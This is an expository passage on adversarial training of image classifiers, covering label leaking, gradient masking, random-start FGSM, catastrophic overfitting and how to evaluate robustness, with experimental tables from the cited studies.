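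Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet, using 50 machines to train an Inception v3 model. They altered half of the 32 images in each batch and gave each altered image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so altered images made up about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a random step size of up to 16 grey levels for each image, because networks trained with a fixed step size became robust only to that size. Training this way lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

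### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with FGSM, it did better on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

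At ε = 8, accuracy on attacked images was 12.1 percentage points higher than on clean images. The attack therefore corrected the network's classification of at least 6,050 of the 50,000 validation images.

FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the pattern of signs depends on that label. A network trained on the perturbed images and their true labels can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. At test time, it can then classify a perturbed photograph correctly even if it could not have classified the clean one. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking.

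A label counts as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, perhaps because iterative attacks produce perturbations that are more varied and harder to recognise. The MNIST network from 2014 leaked labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000 at the worst step size, and nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than it corrected.

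The predicted label, which they recommend using for testing, worked badly in training. A network trained on predicted-label perturbations had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, barely above the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Training with a step towards the least likely class gave 72.2%, so they recommend training with a step towards either that class or a random one.

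### Resistance to one step but not to several

Avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with the one-step least-likely class method and then tested it against several attacks at ε = 16.

| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
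| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network's accuracy was only about 4 percentage points lower under the one-step attack than on clean images. It failed on almost every image under the iterative form of the same attack, and did slightly worse than the ordinary network against the basic iterative method. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. The researchers suggested that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger networks.

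"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found that iterative examples rarely transfer between models and described this as somewhat reassuring. An attacker without access to the weights would have to rely on transferred one-step examples, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

### Gradient masking

The network's resistance to transferred examples was also weaker than it seemed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) re-examines the same Inception v3 and points out that training can lower the loss on one-step examples in two ways. The network can become robust to all small changes, or its loss can bend near each training image so that the gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network. Nothing in the training objective favours the first.

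The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. Suppose an image had a single pixel value, the attack could change it by at most 8 grey levels, and the loss varied as follows.

| Change in grey levels | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The loss rises slightly from −1 to +1, so the derivative at the clean image is positive and FGSM brightens the pixel. At +8 the loss is 0.05, and the network assigns the true class a higher probability than it did on the clean image. Darkening the pixel by 8 would have raised the loss to 4.00, a probability of about 2% for the true class. The network still makes this error, but FGSM misses it because it follows the gradient at the clean image.

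Tramèr and colleagues found that the trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, 0.17 against 0.10, but pointed in a less useful direction. This differs from the case where a near-certain prediction makes the gradient round to zero. The loss after one step was 19% of the highest loss an iterative attack could find for the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the trained one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

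A small random move before the gradient computation can take the image out of the misleading region. In the one-pixel example, the attacker could first move the value by 4 in a random direction and then take a step of 4. The attack succeeds if the random move is to −4, where the slope leads to −8, but fails if it is to +4, where the slope leads back to zero. Tramèr and colleagues tested this idea on ImageNet, keeping the total change within 16 grey levels.

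| Attack | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Taking a random step before the gradient step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, even though the attack still computes only one gradient. This also caused more errors than taking two gradient steps, so a random direction was more useful than the network's own gradient for the first step.

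Tests with transferred images pointed to the same problem. One-step examples made on other networks caused an error of 35–36% on the trained Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for examples made with its own gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, examples made with its own gradient caused far more errors than transferred ones. Perturbations made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing a 31.1% error on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had simply learned to withstand strong perturbations, those made on it should have remained strong against a network without that training. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

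### Training on other networks' perturbations

Gradient masking can arise because the network being trained also determines how strong its training examples are. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, a method they call ensemble adversarial training. The network can't weaken these perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss function, so it has to learn to classify the altered images.

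On Inception ResNet v2, another ImageNet classifier, ordinary adversarial training left an error of 34.5% under the worst of the attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training. The ensemble method reduced that error to 27.0%, but it raised the error under the one-step attack computed on the network itself from 21.4% to 26.0%. A test with that attack alone would therefore have wrongly ranked the ensemble-trained network as less robust.

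The improvement applied only to transferred attacks. An attacker with access to the weights could still fool the ensemble-trained networks by taking several steps, or by making a random move before a single step.

### Starting from a random point

A random move strengthens the attack, so it might also improve the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on such examples using MNIST. It was more than 90% accurate against the randomised single step but only 18% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

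Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the idea work with two changes. They drew the starting change for each pixel value from the whole range between −ε and ε, and they took a full-size step instead of half a step:

1. Draw a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and add α · sign(gradient) to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε.
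4. Update the weights using the image x + δ and its correct label.

Their main comparison used CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training method | Step (α) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
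| FGSM from a random start | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 2 or more | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The step of 16 fails because it removes the benefit of the random start. Wherever a pixel's random change falls between −8 and +8, a step of 16 moves it to or past the edge of the range, and clipping leaves it at exactly −8 or +8. The network then trains only on full-size changes, as it does with ordinary FGSM. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the whole permitted range, including the smaller changes.

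They also trained a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset in about 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. With a limit of 2 grey levels, it was 60.9% accurate on clean images and 43.4% accurate under PGD. With a limit of 4, the figures were 55.5% and 30.2%. An earlier fast method, which reuses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, gave similar robustness but took 52 hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting

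In the two failed runs on CIFAR-10, the network first became fairly robust, then lost nearly all of its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training set). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stayed high.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the collapse by saving the weights of a CIFAR-10 network many times per epoch. In one run of plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. More frequent measurements showed that most of the fall took only 75 batches. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the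 collapse ended in gradient masking.

During the collapse, images with the smallest margins on the clean photograph tended to fail first. A second network, trained independently, lost its robustness on images in a broadly similar order.

Pan also explains why training does not reverse the collapse. He compared the collapsed weights with a still-robust running average of the weights from earlier in training. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so almost nothing pushes them back toward the robust average.

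In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network can resist the step size used in training and still fail at smaller ones. When they trained a network with steps of 8 grey levels, its accuracy against FGSM was high at 6 grey levels but dropped sharply at 2. They call this epsilon overfitting. It matches the earlier ImageNet finding that training with a fixed step size gives robustness only to that size. It also explains why PGD succeeds, since PGD can stop at the smaller changes.

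Two other accounts concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whenever it appears. This would make the collapse similar to label leaking, and in both, accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, which describes how the weights move rather than what the network learns to recognise.

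### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy under PGD suddenly falls. Wong and colleagues checked for this by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch at the end of each epoch. With plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early.

Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the step size during training. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss along the step at its start and at its end. If r is the end slope divided by the starting slope, and the slope changes at a steady rate, the loss peaks at:

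best step = trial step / (1 − r)

In the earlier four-pixel example, the loss initially rises by 0.60 per grey level, and this rate falls by 0.05 with each level. After a trial step of 4, the slope is 0.40, so r is two-thirds and the best step is 12, where the loss peaked. SORA uses a fixed number in place of the trial step and averages r over recent batches. It then gives each pixel value a random step between zero and the estimated best size, so that the network also trains on smaller changes. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

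The cosine similarity between the same two gradients serves as an early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested SORA on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 8 grey levels. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise and omits the clipping. AAER penalises cases where the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

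| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Plain FGSM training also ruined clean accuracy here, unlike in the CIFAR-10 runs. SORA beat the other two methods by a larger margin on clean images than on attacked ones, and it still misclassified more than four-fifths of the attacked images. The perturbation limit was two to four times as large as in the full ImageNet experiments of Wong and colleagues, so the results do not show which method would work best at their smaller limits.

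Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a set of held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best level. This did not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually lost its robustness too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training method that also penalises differences between a network's scores for the clean and altered versions of an image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, although so few runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

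Pan's method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best multi-step method in the comparison. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs, so a random start makes a collapse less likely but does not reliably prevent it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, Pan's method reached 20.5% and random-start FGSM 16.3%. Pan's method never used its reset there, so the improvement came from the underlying training method.

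### FGSM as a test of robustness

FGSM's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that have a misclassified version within the perturbation limit. If FGSM succeeds on 5% of images, the true share could still be close to 100%, as it was for the adversarially trained Inception v3.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Kurakin, therefore advise researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. They write that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and "was never intended to be a strong attack". They also warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is strong.

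FGSM is still useful as one part of a set of comparisons. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose gradient masking or a badly configured attack:

- Iterative attacks should succeed more often than single-step ones.
- Attacks that use the network's own gradients should succeed more often than transferred images, random noise or attacks that use only the network's outputs.
- A larger perturbation limit should raise the success rate, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

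The adversarially trained Inception v3 fails the second check if the only gradient attack is a single step, because transferred images fooled it more often than that step did. The network that leaked labels fails the third check, since its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.7% as the step grew from 2 to 8 grey levels. But the third check is less informative for one-step attacks, because even on the ordinary Inception v3, a longer step towards the least likely class sometimes restored the correct answer.

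Adding a few steps to the attack may not be enough to reveal the collapse either. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack fooled the network on most images. The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under a strong attack is more informative than either figure alone. It was 4 to 6 percentage points for the robustly trained CIFAR-100 models described earlier, but more than 40 points for a collapsed network.

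Xie and colleagues tested 11 leading adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench with 100-step attacks and with AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps by their count. At the leaderboard's perturbation limit of 4 grey levels, the models kept between 47.6% and 58.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues also designed an attack that maximises the difference between the probabilities of the strongest wrong class and the true class. The ImageNet models' accuracy under this attack was within 0.4 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, and the attack took about 3% of the running time.
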